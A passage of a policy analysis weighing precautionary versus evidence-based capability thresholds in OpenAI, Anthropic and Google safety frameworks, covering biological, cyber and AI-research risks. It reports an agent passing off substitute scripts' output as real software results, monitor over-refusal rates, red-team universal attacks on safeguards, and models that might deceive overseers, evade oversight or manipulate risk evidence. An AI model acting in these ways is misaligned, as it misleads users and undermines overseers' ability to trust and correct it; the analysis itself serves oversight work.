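- On questions about know-how that people usually pick up only by doing the work, it beat the 63% scored by an expert at the 80th percentile. It did not reach 80%, the score for the experts' consensus answers.

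OpenAI also had SecureBio, an outside biosecurity research organisation, test the agent. The agent correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 had averaged 1.5. The agent also designed DNA fragments almost perfectly and partly succeeded at a task on obtaining a pathogen despite existing controls. When it could not run a piece of biological design software, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the real software's results.

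Seven experts then spent three to five hours each with a version of the model that did not refuse requests. They saw substantial potential for uplift, mainly for graduate students and for researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. They thought an inexperienced user would still need practical skills and judgement. The model also made mistakes that could lead even a semi-experienced person to waste months of work and thousands of dollars.

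None of this shows that the model had reached a threshold defined by help to novices. OpenAI based its decision on the trend. Its previous models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and it argued that a series of seemingly minor steps can take a model past the threshold. This is a good reason not to rely on comparing each model with the one before it, since a developer could find only a small improvement every time and never notice the crossing. Anthropic gave a similar reason for not relying on its creative biology questions to rule out ASL-4.

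Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, was one of two employees who defended the decision on social media. He argued that getting materials is a bigger obstacle to building nuclear weapons than biological ones, so security against biological weapons depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill. ChatGPT agent without safeguards, he argued, could narrow the knowledge gap. He could not "say for sure" that the model enabled a novice to cause severe harm, but he thought that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development*).

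Keren Gu, a safety researcher, described High as a "risk-based threshold" for models that could significantly lower the barriers to misuse, "even if risk isn't certain". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, reproduced her posts in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*. Gu's description makes uncertainty part of the definition, so a model that might well have the ability already counts as High, whereas the system card treats the threshold as the ability itself, which OpenAI was unsure the model had. The safeguards are the same under both readings, but under Gu's the designation would not be precautionary.

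OpenAI trained the agent to refuse all requests for help with weapons and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use biology, which could serve either medicine or an attack. Two automated monitors check all of the agent's traffic. The first picks out conversations about biology, and the second classifies whether the content is dangerous enough to block. OpenAI also bans users who seek help with biological weapons, may report them to the police in extreme cases, and pays selected researchers to find ways around the protections.

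OpenAI tested the agent, with its safeguards on, on people with science and engineering backgrounds outside biology. They answered questions about producing abrin, a plant toxin, and anthrax, once with ordinary search tools and once with the agent as well. The average score on abrin was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. On anthrax it was 37.8% without and 36.9% with. OpenAI tested whether the effect was larger than a benchmark it had set in advance (0.6 standard deviations) and got p-values of 0.95 and 0.99. A non-significant result is usually weak evidence, but values this close to 1 mean that effects as small as the observed ones would be unusual if the true effect were at the benchmark, which suggests that the agent gave no large advantage. Because the safeguards were on, the result is evidence that they worked, but it is little evidence about whether the underlying model had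 crossed the threshold.

OpenAI used the same wording for its next flagship in August. The *GPT-5* system card says the company decided to treat the reasoning model "similarly to ChatGPT agent" and repeats that OpenAI had no definitive evidence. By 2026 the caveat was less prominent. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) introduces the model as the first in OpenAI's faster Instant line that the company was "treating as" High in biology and cybersecurity. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* card, for a life-science model, says simply that OpenAI was doing as it had done for GPT-5.5.

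In the July 2026 *GPT-5.6 System Card*, OpenAI says it is "treating" all three models in the family as High in biology and cybersecurity, but that none of them "reach" High in AI self-improvement. The word "treating" leaves open whether OpenAI has found the capability or still cannot rule it out. OpenAI now normally starts by treating a new model as High in biology, and it took the same precaution in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex and, at first, with GPT-6 Astra.

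### The arguments for acting on doubt

Supporters of the rule-out standard first point to the harm a mistake could cause. OpenAI wrote in June 2025 that it was not acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding on safeguards, as quoted in BABL AI's *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears 'High' Capability Threshold in Biology*. An attack would be the most convincing evidence that a model had crossed the threshold, but by then the safeguards would be too late. Mowshowitz made the same point about ChatGPT agent: "The time to use such safeguards is when you might need them". Anthropic added in its policy that a model above CBRN-3 could greatly increase the number of people able to cause this kind of damage, with no clear reason to expect defences to improve by as much.

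The cost formula from the previous section makes the Opus 4 decision fairly easy to defend. If there was a one-in-three chance that the model was past the level Anthropic considered acceptable, safeguards were worthwhile as long as the harm they would prevent was more than about twice the cost of applying them needlessly. That is a low bar when the harm could be a pandemic. But the one-in-three figure applies only to plans on paper, and someone who thinks hands-on skill is the real obstacle would put the chance of a dangerous crossing much lower. They might still accept the safeguards, because even a 2% chance can justify them if an attack could have thousands of victims.

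Precautions bring less benefit if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, a news commentary, credited OpenAI with taking precautions but noted that the public was relying on the goodwill of AI companies, not all of which were behaving responsibly. Supporters can answer that somebody has to go first, and Mowshowitz hoped that OpenAI's decision would be a wake-up call to other developers.

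A second argument is that test results are only a lower bound on ability. OpenAI's card reports that while SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the product apparently changed and began to answer after a single step of about 15 seconds, instead of carrying out long chains of searches and reasoning as before. It scored lower than o3 on the affected questions, so anyone who saw only those scores would have underestimated the model. Anthropic also found that the final versions of its models did better on one virology task than the versions without safety training that it had used for the test.

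Tests can also overstate an ability. OpenAI warned that a model with web access may find the answers to test questions online, and Anthropic found that models could do well on some computational biology tasks by recalling published work. Even if a test establishes a minimum for how well a model answers virology questions, it doesn't establish a minimum for how much the model could help someone make a weapon. The lower-bound argument is a strong reason to distrust low scores, but it is not evidence that a model with high scores is dangerous.

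Proving that a model has crossed a threshold also takes a long time. Anthropic reported that the closer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether it has crossed. Evidence of a crossing comes mostly from trials with people, which few companies were running. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven developers, listed such a trial only for Anthropic. Under an evidence-of-crossing standard, a developer without trials could have released one model after another before anyone had the evidence to restrict them.

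Epoch AI's analysis supports this reasoning from outside the companies. Epoch AI examined eight developers' biological tests and concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. It still considered Anthropic "largely justified" in activating ASL-3, because the tests made the risk plausible and could not rule it out. Someone who accepts these findings could decide against activating ASL-3 only by also holding that doubt should count in favour of release.

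Anthropic also argues for starting early on the grounds that safeguards improve with practice. OpenAI's experience supports this. Over four rounds of testing and repair, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal attacks (methods that reliably get past the protections on many different questions) that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven. Sixteen biologists with experience of such tests made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk limits. OpenAI fixed these or decided on review that the content was allowed.

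But a developer can get some of this practice without a precautionary designation. Anthropic tested its new filters on Sonnet 3.7, a model it had already cleared, by offering rewards to anyone who could defeat them. A limited trial doesn't include ordinary traffic, however, which shows how often the filters block innocent users. Anthropic expected its first version to be imperfect and planned to correct it based on experience with ordinary use. If it had waited until it was sure that a model had crossed the threshold, it would have had to make those corrections while a dangerous model was in use.

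Supporters also point out that a company can undo a precaution. If Anthropic had later shown that Opus 4 was below the threshold, it could have switched off the filters. A company that misses a crossing cannot take back a stolen model or the instructions its model has already given. This difference favours acting first and investigating afterwards.

In practice, a company may find it hard to reverse the decision. It would need the evidence it could not produce before the release, and its next model will probably be more capable. OpenAI was still treating new models as High in biology a year after ChatGPT agent. That may be right for those models, but a company that calls a safeguard provisional should also specify what evidence would lead it to remove the safeguard. Anthropic said it could remove its safeguards if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold, but it did not say what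 test result would establish that.

### Blocked biology research

The safeguards also stop people with good reasons to ask about dangerous biology. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, OpenAI's second monitor caught 84% of the content it should block, but about 35% of what it flagged should have been let through. OpenAI accepted this because it prioritized catching dangerous exchanges. The 35% figure could be higher or lower in everyday use, because ordinary questions are easier to classify but very few are dangerous. The biologists who tested the safeguards also reported 25 cases in which the agent seemed needlessly cautious.

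Better monitors would still block some legitimate research. OpenAI's category of high-risk dual-use biology includes help with designing, modifying or growing self-replicating biological agents, even for vaccines and medicines. A vaccine researcher who asks for detailed help with such work should therefore expect a refusal when the system works as intended.

Both companies planned exceptions. OpenAI was building a programme to give vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences a less restricted version, which would answer dual-use questions in detail but still refuse to help with weapons. Anthropic aimed its first filters only at biological weapons and expected mistakes to affect a narrow range of traffic. It offers exemptions from some filters to vetted organisations with which it already has a relationship. A large institute can probably get through vetting more easily than an independent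 researcher or a new laboratory. Nikki Teran, in *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's blog, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence but asked how its programme would balance research needs against security.

Nobody has published a good estimate of how much research these refusals delay or prevent. The objection is strongest against a developer that tolerates very little doubt and so restricts many harmless models. It is weaker when there is a substantial chance that the model has crossed the threshold, as with Opus 4, and when researchers can get exemptions.

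### The charge of publicity

When a company warns that its new model might help someone build a biological weapon, it is also saying that the model is very capable. Some readers suspect that companies issue these warnings to promote their models. eWeek highlighted that OpenAI published its June warning a day after accepting a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense, though the timing alone doesn't prove the motive.

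Mowshowitz could understand someone dismissing Anthropic as paranoid or as trying to sell something, but he did not think either explanation was plausible for OpenAI. This defence is weak because OpenAI was launching a product that day and had as much reason as any company to make it sound impressive. One commenter on his post raised a related worry about "safety-washing", meaning safeguards that sound serious but would not stop a moderately determined person.

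The precautions are better evidence against the charge, because a company that only wanted attention could have issued the warning without them. Anthropic put more than 100 security controls in place, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its models, and it accepted that its filters would need extra computing power. OpenAI accepted that it would annoy legitimate users. FAR.AI, an outside safety research organisation, spent 40 hours attacking the safeguards on OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and found three partial weaknesses, each of which let an attack through some layers of protection but not all. It concluded that the agent seemed more resistant than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

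A company can benefit from publicity about a risk and still be right about the risk. The evidence for the Opus 4 decision, including the trial scores, the virology tasks and the reports from outside testers, does not depend on what Anthropic hoped to gain from the announcement. But Anthropic and OpenAI chose most of the tests and published only part of the results, so outsiders have to take much of the evidence on trust.

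## The case for requiring evidence that the threshold has been crossed

No major AI developer seems to defend the evidence-of-crossing standard by name. Any case for it therefore has to be reconstructed from what the companies' policies allow and how they have decided particular cases, and they might reject parts of it. Still, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all reached conclusions that fit the standard, sometimes while acting on doubt about another ability of the same model.

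OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provides the clearest written basis for requiring evidence of crossing. If a model stays below the trigger scores on the automated tests, the company's advisory group "may conclude" that it lacks High or Critical capability. The framework does not require anyone to show first that the tests would have detected the capability, so a model can pass because the tests were poor.

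OpenAI goes further for models made from other models, whether by training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, retraining a model on new material, or compressing it. If OpenAI had already determined that the original was below High, the new version ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its capability has increased significantly. This is sensible for compression, which seldom adds ability, but riskier for retraining, which can add a skill that nobody thought to test for.

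OpenAI also wants its tests to have high precision and high recall. Precision is the share of flagged models that have crossed the threshold, and recall is the share of models over the threshold that the tests flag. A company could achieve perfect recall by flagging every model, but most of its warnings might then be false. A supporter of the evidence-of-crossing standard can argue that precision matters too, and that counting every doubtful case as a crossing lowers it.

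The ordinary meaning of "threshold" also gives the standard some support. In its comparison of twelve developers' policies, METR describes capability thresholds as levels at which particular abilities would pose severe risk and require new mitigations. Read literally, this means a developer must add the mitigations when its model has the ability, and suspecting that it does is not enough.

### Google's two steps

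Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold on its tests below the Critical Capability Level. If a model reaches the alert threshold, the company assesses it further before deciding whether it has reached the critical level. In version 2 of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company wrote that most of its response plans would focus on mitigations. For misuse, these are security against theft of the model and safeguards on the model in use, such as safety training and filters.

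Medical screening works in a similar way. A cheap test that misses few cases comes first, and a more exact test follows for anyone it flags. Suppose that ten out of 100 models really are dangerous, and that the alert flags all ten along with 30 harmless ones. The second assessment then clearly identifies six of the dangerous models and clears 20 of the harmless ones. The other 14 cases, four dangerous and ten harmless, remain unclear. These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on the unclear cases:

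| Policy | Dangerous models restricted | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict every model that sets off the alert | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Assess further, restrict the unclear cases | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Assess further, release the unclear cases | 6 | 4 | 0 |

A second assessment helps under either standard, because it settles 26 of the 40 flagged cases. But the developer still needs a rule for the remaining 14, and an alert threshold does not provide one.

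According to the AI Agent Index, a database of AI agents hosted at MIT, Google had earlier concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not crossed the first critical levels for uplift or autonomy. Google tested autonomy with RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. It also concluded that the model was below both levels for instrumental reasoning, an ability it tracks because of the risk that a model will deceive its overseers.

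Later models came closer to the critical level for cybersecurity. Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold, and so did Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google based on it. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an entry in an archive that tracks companies' published terms, records that Google found the newer model below the critical level but kept its mitigations active. Google therefore took precautions because of the alert without declaring that the model had reached the critical level.

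That determination could have been made under either standard, as could any statement that a model "has not reached" a level. Google may have shown that the help to attackers was too small to matter, which would satisfy the rule-out standard. Or it may only have failed to find enough help, which would satisfy only the evidence-of-crossing standard.

Google has since added a formal stage, called Tracked Capability Levels, below the critical levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the company's latest framework, explains that these levels start a proportionate process of assessment and mitigation once a risk becomes significant. Unlike an alert threshold, which is a test score, a Tracked Capability Level is a level of ability. Google can now respond to a moderately dangerous ability without broadening the definition of a critical one.

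Google moved towards the rule-out standard with Gemini 4 Argon. *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz's review of the model's safety documents, quotes Google as saying that it "cannot rule out" that the model, without mitigations, is approaching several levels. These include the first critical levels for cyberattacks and for biological information, and a Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness. The cyberattack level indicates a potential for significant uplift to people planning high-impact attacks, and the stealth level concerns a model's potential to evade human oversight.

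Approaching a critical level is a weaker condition than reaching it, so Google did not say that it was treating Argon as over either level. But it introduced mitigations in response to the model's improved abilities without finding that Argon had crossed either one, so Argon is a poor example of waiting for evidence of crossing on cyberattacks and biology.

Mowshowitz noticed that developers increasingly run a variety of tests and then make a holistic assessment. He thought this could work in a company with a strong safety culture that followed the spirit of its rules, but would fail completely in one that only wanted to appear safe. He said the three major companies' practical decisions had seemed reasonable so far, but complained that none of them would commit to anything. A company making a holistic assessment can apply either standard, and outsiders may be unable to tell which it used.

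### Mythos 5 and novel weapons

Claude Mythos 5 is a harder case. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic said the model could give well-resourced actors significant uplift, but judged that it had not crossed CB-2, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

These statements can both be true. In the February version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic set two conditions for the novel weapons threshold. The model had to be able to significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, obtain and use weapons. Those weapons also had to have the potential to cause far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic revised the threshold in May. If the new wording kept both conditions, evidence of significant uplift would satisfy only the first.

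Nobody can safely test the second condition directly. Under the rule-out standard, a company that had found significant uplift would have to show that the uplift did not extend to weapons worse than a pandemic. Under the evidence-of-crossing standard, it could treat the model as below the threshold until someone showed that it did. Anthropic's judgement looks more like the evidence-of-crossing standard, although the company may have had good evidence that Mythos 5 performed poorly on novel designs.

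The judgement is defensible. CB-1 already covers help with known weapons, and if Anthropic counted every sign of serious uplift as a crossing of CB-2, it would no longer have a separate category for models that could help create something much worse.

Under the February policy, wrongly concluding that a model had not crossed the novel weapons threshold would also have affected its safeguards less than the severity of the threshold suggests. For a model over the threshold, Anthropic planned to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to work with policymakers on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats. It reserved much stronger measures for its recommendations to the whole industry, including security that would probably stop well-resourced groups from stealing the model. It said it could not commit to those recommendations alone. The mistake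 would therefore have left some uses less protected, but it would not have removed the basic safeguards.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

All three companies have reported findings about automating AI research that fit the evidence-of-crossing standard. In the February policy, Anthropic said it would consider its threshold reached once "we determine" that a model could fit two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. Anthropic later clarified that this meant doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, rather than doubling researchers' productivity.

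For Claude Opus 5.5, in September 2026, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of AI progress attributable to AI. Proving a crossing would require showing that progress had doubled, that the faster pace had lasted, and that AI was the cause. Missing evidence on any of these points counts against a crossing. Even a clear acceleration might leave the cause in doubt, because more chips, more staff or a new training method could also speed up progress.

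The finding also concerns whether a sustained doubling has already happened, while the policy's threshold refers to what a model *could* do. A new model has had no time to produce a sustained doubling, so if Anthropic relied mainly on observed progress, it could hardly have found a crossing on the day it released Opus 5.5, whatever the model was capable of.

Suppose progress normally adds 10 points a year to some index of AI capabilities, and the index can be wrong by 3 points. After three months at double speed, the index would have risen by 5 points instead of 2.5. That difference is smaller than the possible error, so nobody could be sure that progress had sped up. After a year, the difference would be 10 points and easy to see, but the company would already have made two years of progress.

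In the same policy, Anthropic says a model reaches the sabotage threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it is "plausible" that it could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic therefore used different standards within one policy, accepting plausibility for sabotage but waiting for a determination on AI research.

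Google reached a similar conclusion about Argon. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. It also finds that some parts of the work are becoming automated, while humans remain involved.

Simple arithmetic shows how both findings can hold. If AI makes 40% of the work ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job takes 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of the original time. It is about 1.6 times as fast, well short of a doubling. In general, if AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times faster, the total speed-up is:

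1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

The same formula also gives a reason to worry, because most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few tasks. If AI did its share instantly, automating 50% of the work would double the speed, automating 90% would multiply it by ten, and automating 99% would multiply it by 100. A company that has seen little acceleration may therefore be closer to a large speedup than its past results suggest.

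OpenAI's determinations follow the same pattern. It said that none of the GPT-5.6 models "reach" High in AI self-improvement, instead of using the precautionary wording it used for biology and cybersecurity. This suggests that OpenAI either was more confident in that result or expected more evidence before declaring a crossing. OpenAI determines the level for each ability separately, so assigning GPT-6 Astra the Critical level in cybersecurity in September did not put the model at any particular level in self-improvement.

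The High level for self-improvement is also hard to test, because OpenAI defines it by comparison with its researchers' work in 2024 and nobody can observe what the same researchers would be doing now without AI. The company can compare times on set tasks or ask its staff, but both are proxies for the effect on the whole organisation.

Still, developers have good reason to treat AI research differently from biological weapons, because they can watch their own laboratories but not everyone who might attempt an attack. If a developer would probably notice that a model had crossed the AI research threshold, then not having noticed is evidence that it hasn't.

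Suppose that a company initially thinks there is a 30% chance that its model has crossed. It believes that it would notice a crossing 90% of the time and would never see a false sign of one. If it sees nothing, the probability falls to:

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) ≈ 4%

If the model is only two weeks old, the company might notice a real crossing 20% of the time. Seeing nothing would then reduce the probability that the model has crossed the threshold only to about 26%. The case for waiting is much stronger for a model the company has used and monitored for months than for one it has just finished training.

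### When every new model is over the threshold

As models improve, developers find it harder to rule out dangerous abilities. Mowshowitz saw this trend at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. If being unable to rule out an ability is enough, developers may soon treat every new frontier model as having crossed the same threshold. OpenAI already comes close to this by normally treating new models as High in biology. If every new model had the same designation, customers and regulators could no longer use it to tell a model that might help a novice make a weapon from one that certainly would.

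The rule-out standard could also weaken the incentive to test. It rewards a developer for running a larger study when the study might clear the model. If no new model has a realistic chance of being cleared, the study costs money and won't change the result. The evidence-of-crossing standard doesn't reward testing either, but it reserves the designation for models that someone has learned something about.

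One answer is that thresholds exist mainly to decide which models need safeguards, and ranking models is secondary. If every new model might help someone cause mass casualties, every new model should have safeguards. People who want to compare models can use test scores, higher thresholds or intermediate stages such as Google's Tracked Capability Levels.

A strict demand for evidence can also make the designation useless, because it may leave every model below the threshold. A company that relied on the unreachable upper cut-off in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 trial would have put strong and weak models in the same category.

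### Costs to defenders

Needless restrictions are especially harmful in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers need many of the same skills. Someone repairing a program has to find the flaw first, and often check whether an attacker could exploit it. If a developer restricts a model because it might help attackers, software teams may not fix flaws that the model would have found.

Gemini 4 Carbon, the successor to Argon, illustrates what defenders could lose. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026) reports that the model can spend days investigating and fixing bugs in large codebases. Google's Chrome team said it was more than ten times better at producing high-quality fixes than another laboratory's large model. With its guardrails off, Carbon scored 88.2% on a test of finding flaws in real software, 71.0% on a test of fixing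 them, and 54.8% on a test of determining whether they could be exploited.

Google's claims about Chrome are hard for outsiders to check. Even if accurate, they do not show that Google should release such a model to everyone at once, because attackers could also use it to find flaws. Whether it helps defenders more than attackers depends partly on how quickly defenders can install fixes, and some organisations take months.

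Developers can reduce the downside by giving defenders access first. Google said it would release Argon without cyber guardrails to trusted defenders and its own teams, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet*. Google also gave Carbon first to a subset of cyber defenders and planned to add trusted partners gradually. On 10 November, twelve days after Help Net Security described that plan, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*.

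This is a strong reply to the claim that caution must keep useful models from defenders. It is weaker for people outside the trusted group, such as a volunteer who maintains widely used free software or a biologist who lacks the connections to get an exemption. For them, a precautionary restriction has much the same effect as one based on proof, and the developer should count their loss of access when it decides how much doubt to accept.

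### Stopping development on a suspicion

Crossing the highest thresholds can require much more than adding a filter. For Critical capability in any of its three categories, OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A company might be willing to add filters when there is a 5% chance that its model has crossed a threshold, but want better evidence before it stops work on its most important model.

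The earlier cost formula partly supports this. In its first example, the cut-off for applying safeguards was 1/51, or about 2%. If a halt costs ten times as much as the safeguards and prevents the same total harm, the cut-off for halting is 10/51, or about 20%. At a 13% chance of a crossing, the company should then apply the safeguards but not halt.

But the harm is probably greater at the higher level. OpenAI says that a Critical biological capability could cause millions of deaths, while its definition of severe harm starts at thousands. If a halt costs ten times as much but also prevents ten times as much harm, the cut-off returns to 2%. If the harm grows by a larger factor than the cost, the company should act on less evidence than it would at the lower level.

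OpenAI says that models "forecasted to reach" Critical capability, its highest level, present severe dangers and require additional safeguards during development, so its own policy calls for caution at that level before there is proof. A company can shorten any halt by specifying those safeguards in advance. The expense of stopping is therefore a good reason to prepare early, but it justifies waiting for proof only if the halt would prevent little harm.

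### A cautious company among less cautious ones

A developer that acts when it cannot rule out a crossing may fall behind rivals that wait for evidence of one. In its February policy, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to build protections while others continued without strong ones, the world could become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

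Governments have also sometimes waited for proof, as the United States did under its old law on industrial chemicals. A supporter of the evidence-of-crossing standard could argue that a clear demonstration of danger might persuade a rival or a legislature when a company's doubts probably would not.

That may be true, but it gives a company a reason to collect and publish evidence of danger. It does not show that the company should regard its model as safe in the meantime. The chemicals law is also a discouraging example, because it gave companies little reason to look for that evidence.

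Anthropic's argument is about what one company should do after a crossing, and it does not establish how much evidence the company needs before saying that a crossing has occurred. A developer could admit that it cannot rule out a crossing and explain that it will not stop alone because its rivals would continue. Outsiders would then know that the danger was unresolved, which they would not learn if the developer said the model was below the threshold.

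OpenAI handles competition differently. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only after rigorously confirming that this has happened. It must also find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other company. Under these conditions, doubt is a reason to keep the safeguards, and a company can respond to its rivals without requiring proof of danger from its own tests.

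### Evidence that comes too late

For some abilities, the clearest evidence of a crossing appears only after the harm has begun. One of OpenAI's two signs of Critical self-improvement is much faster generational improvement, sustained for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and gives the example of an improvement like that from its model o1 to o3 taking only four weeks. If "several months" means four, the company would have produced about four new generations before it could confirm the crossing this way.

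OpenAI does have an earlier sign, a research agent with superhuman ability, so it need not wait for the lagging one. But it would still have to decide when an agent was good enough to count. If it required conclusive evidence for that too, it might end up waiting for the months of acceleration anyway.

Models that do much of the research could also make the evidence less reliable. Anthropic warned that AI systems at this level might do much of the analysis behind risk assessments while having strong abilities to deceive and to hide or manipulate evidence. It recommended that developers seriously consider that much of the key evidence might be suspect. A company that waits for proof that a model has crossed the threshold might therefore be relying on that same model to help find the proof.

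Earlier thresholds with lighter requirements would reduce the damage from waiting for evidence. Anthropic suggested that it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for AI research, with less demanding versions of the same requirements. A developer could then improve its security and monitoring when, for example, AI began to complete whole research projects without help, and delay the most expensive measures until it had stronger evidence. It would still have to set the last threshold low enough to leave time to act.

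## The case for reporting risk instead of declaring a threshold crossed or not

Both standards end in a yes or a no. A developer that accepts at most a 5% chance of a crossing has to treat a model at 6% the same way as a model at 40%, and it tells the public in both cases that it cannot rule out a crossing. The developer could instead publish its estimate of the risk, with the evidence and reasoning behind it, and base its decisions on that argument.

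Anthropic moved a long way towards this position in February 2026, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the rules under which it had applied precautionary safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic wrote in its announcement of the new policy that capability levels set in advance had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it.

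Its main example of this "zone of ambiguity" is biology. Anthropic's models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue strongly from those tests that a model's risk is low, but passing them isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic also supported a large laboratory trial, but found the results ambiguous, especially because more powerful models are available by the time such long studies finish.

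The delay weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. A finding that an old model clearly helped novices probably holds for a stronger successor too, but the successor might help them even if the old model clearly did not.

The zone of ambiguity is the range from *a* to *b* defined earlier, and Anthropic could not finish better tests quickly enough to move its models out of it.

### Anthropic's complaint about its own rule

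The old rule had worked for Anthropic's own models. The company put ASL-3 safeguards in place at a cost it considered reasonable, and developed better filters because the policy required them. Anthropic had less success persuading others to act.

Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the company could protect it and then show the evidence to governments and other developers, so that they would require similar protections. A company that only says it cannot rule out a danger has little evidence to show them. Anthropic concluded that its internal uncertainty gave it "a weak external case" for industry-wide action.

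Anthropic also gave two other reasons for the rewrite: governments had moved slowly on AI safety and shifted their attention to competitiveness and growth, and one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for the highest levels alone. It cited a report by the research institute RAND on preventing the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). RAND considered security against the most capable states "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from the national security community. Under the old rule, doubt about a future model could therefore have forced Anthropic to stop until it met a condition it could not meet alone.

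These are good reasons not to tie an indefinite halt to one company's uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold, but they don't justify leaving that model without filters. Anthropic promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help with known chemical and biological weapons. A Risk Report may also be no more persuasive to governments than a precautionary designation was, since it has to rely on the same ambiguous tests.

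Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of the new policy at Anthropic, has defended it in a personal capacity on different grounds. He thought the old rule was distorting the company's judgement. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the highest thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down, which would have hurt the company badly and, in his view, done little to benefit the public. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He did not think the company had made unreasonable calls, but he expected people to write more honestly about risk if their conclusions did not automatically have such severe consequences.

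Karnofsky also argued that companies respond best to targets that are ambitious but achievable. Making Claude harder to trick into helping with biological weapons was such a target, and many teams worked together to meet it. The ASL-4 goals seemed so remote that teams felt much less urgency about them. Karnofsky helped develop the original idea of these policies in 2023, so he was partly criticising his own work. But he was also an Anthropic employee defending a change that gave his employer more freedom.

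### What replaced the old rule

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's publicly available models and any internal model that poses significant additional risk. In it, Anthropic has to describe how someone could use its models to cause a catastrophe, or how the models could cause one themselves. It also has to describe what its tests found and what protections it has. It then estimates the remaining risk and explains whether the benefits justify it.

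A risk estimate can include information that a threshold determination leaves out, such as how well safeguards work. In an invented example, Model A has a 40% chance of being able to help a novice make a weapon, and its safeguards stop 99% of attempts to get that help. Model B has a 10% chance of being able to help, but its safeguards stop only 80% of attempts. The probability that a given attempt succeeds is 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.4% for Model A and 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% for Model B. Model B is less likely to have crossed the threshold, but an attempt to misuse it is five times as likely to succeed.

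Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has this kind of structure. It divides its argument about the danger of models pursuing goals their developers did not intend into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that harm from known problems is low. Readers who doubt one claim can see what else depends on it. However, many of the conclusions use words such as "low" and "very unlikely", and one reader may take "very unlikely" to mean 1% while another takes it to mean 10%.

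The policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, safeguards, alignment (making models behave as intended) and policy work. Anthropic grades its own progress and doesn't promise to stop development if it misses a goal. One goal was to build an internal method for getting past its chemical and biological filters, which had to find at least as much as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company completed this on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the programmes the company had run from April to September. This goal was demanding and had a clear test, whereas an earlier one was only to launch some ambitious security research projects, which Anthropic had done by April.

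For each capability threshold, the policy also separates Anthropic's own plans from its stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic has not promised to follow alone. For models that could help create novel weapons, for example, the policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
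|---|---|---|
| When a much more capable model is ready | Show that it is far enough below every threshold, or apply the next safeguards | Publish a discussion of how it changes the latest Risk Report |
| If safeguards are not good enough | Do not train or deploy the model | Explain whether the benefits justify the risk, and delay only in certain situations |
| Safeguards for the highest levels | Anthropic has to meet them | Anthropic has its own plans, and recommends stricter measures to the industry |
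| Final approval | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people, plus the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the case depends heavily on the risk from rivals |

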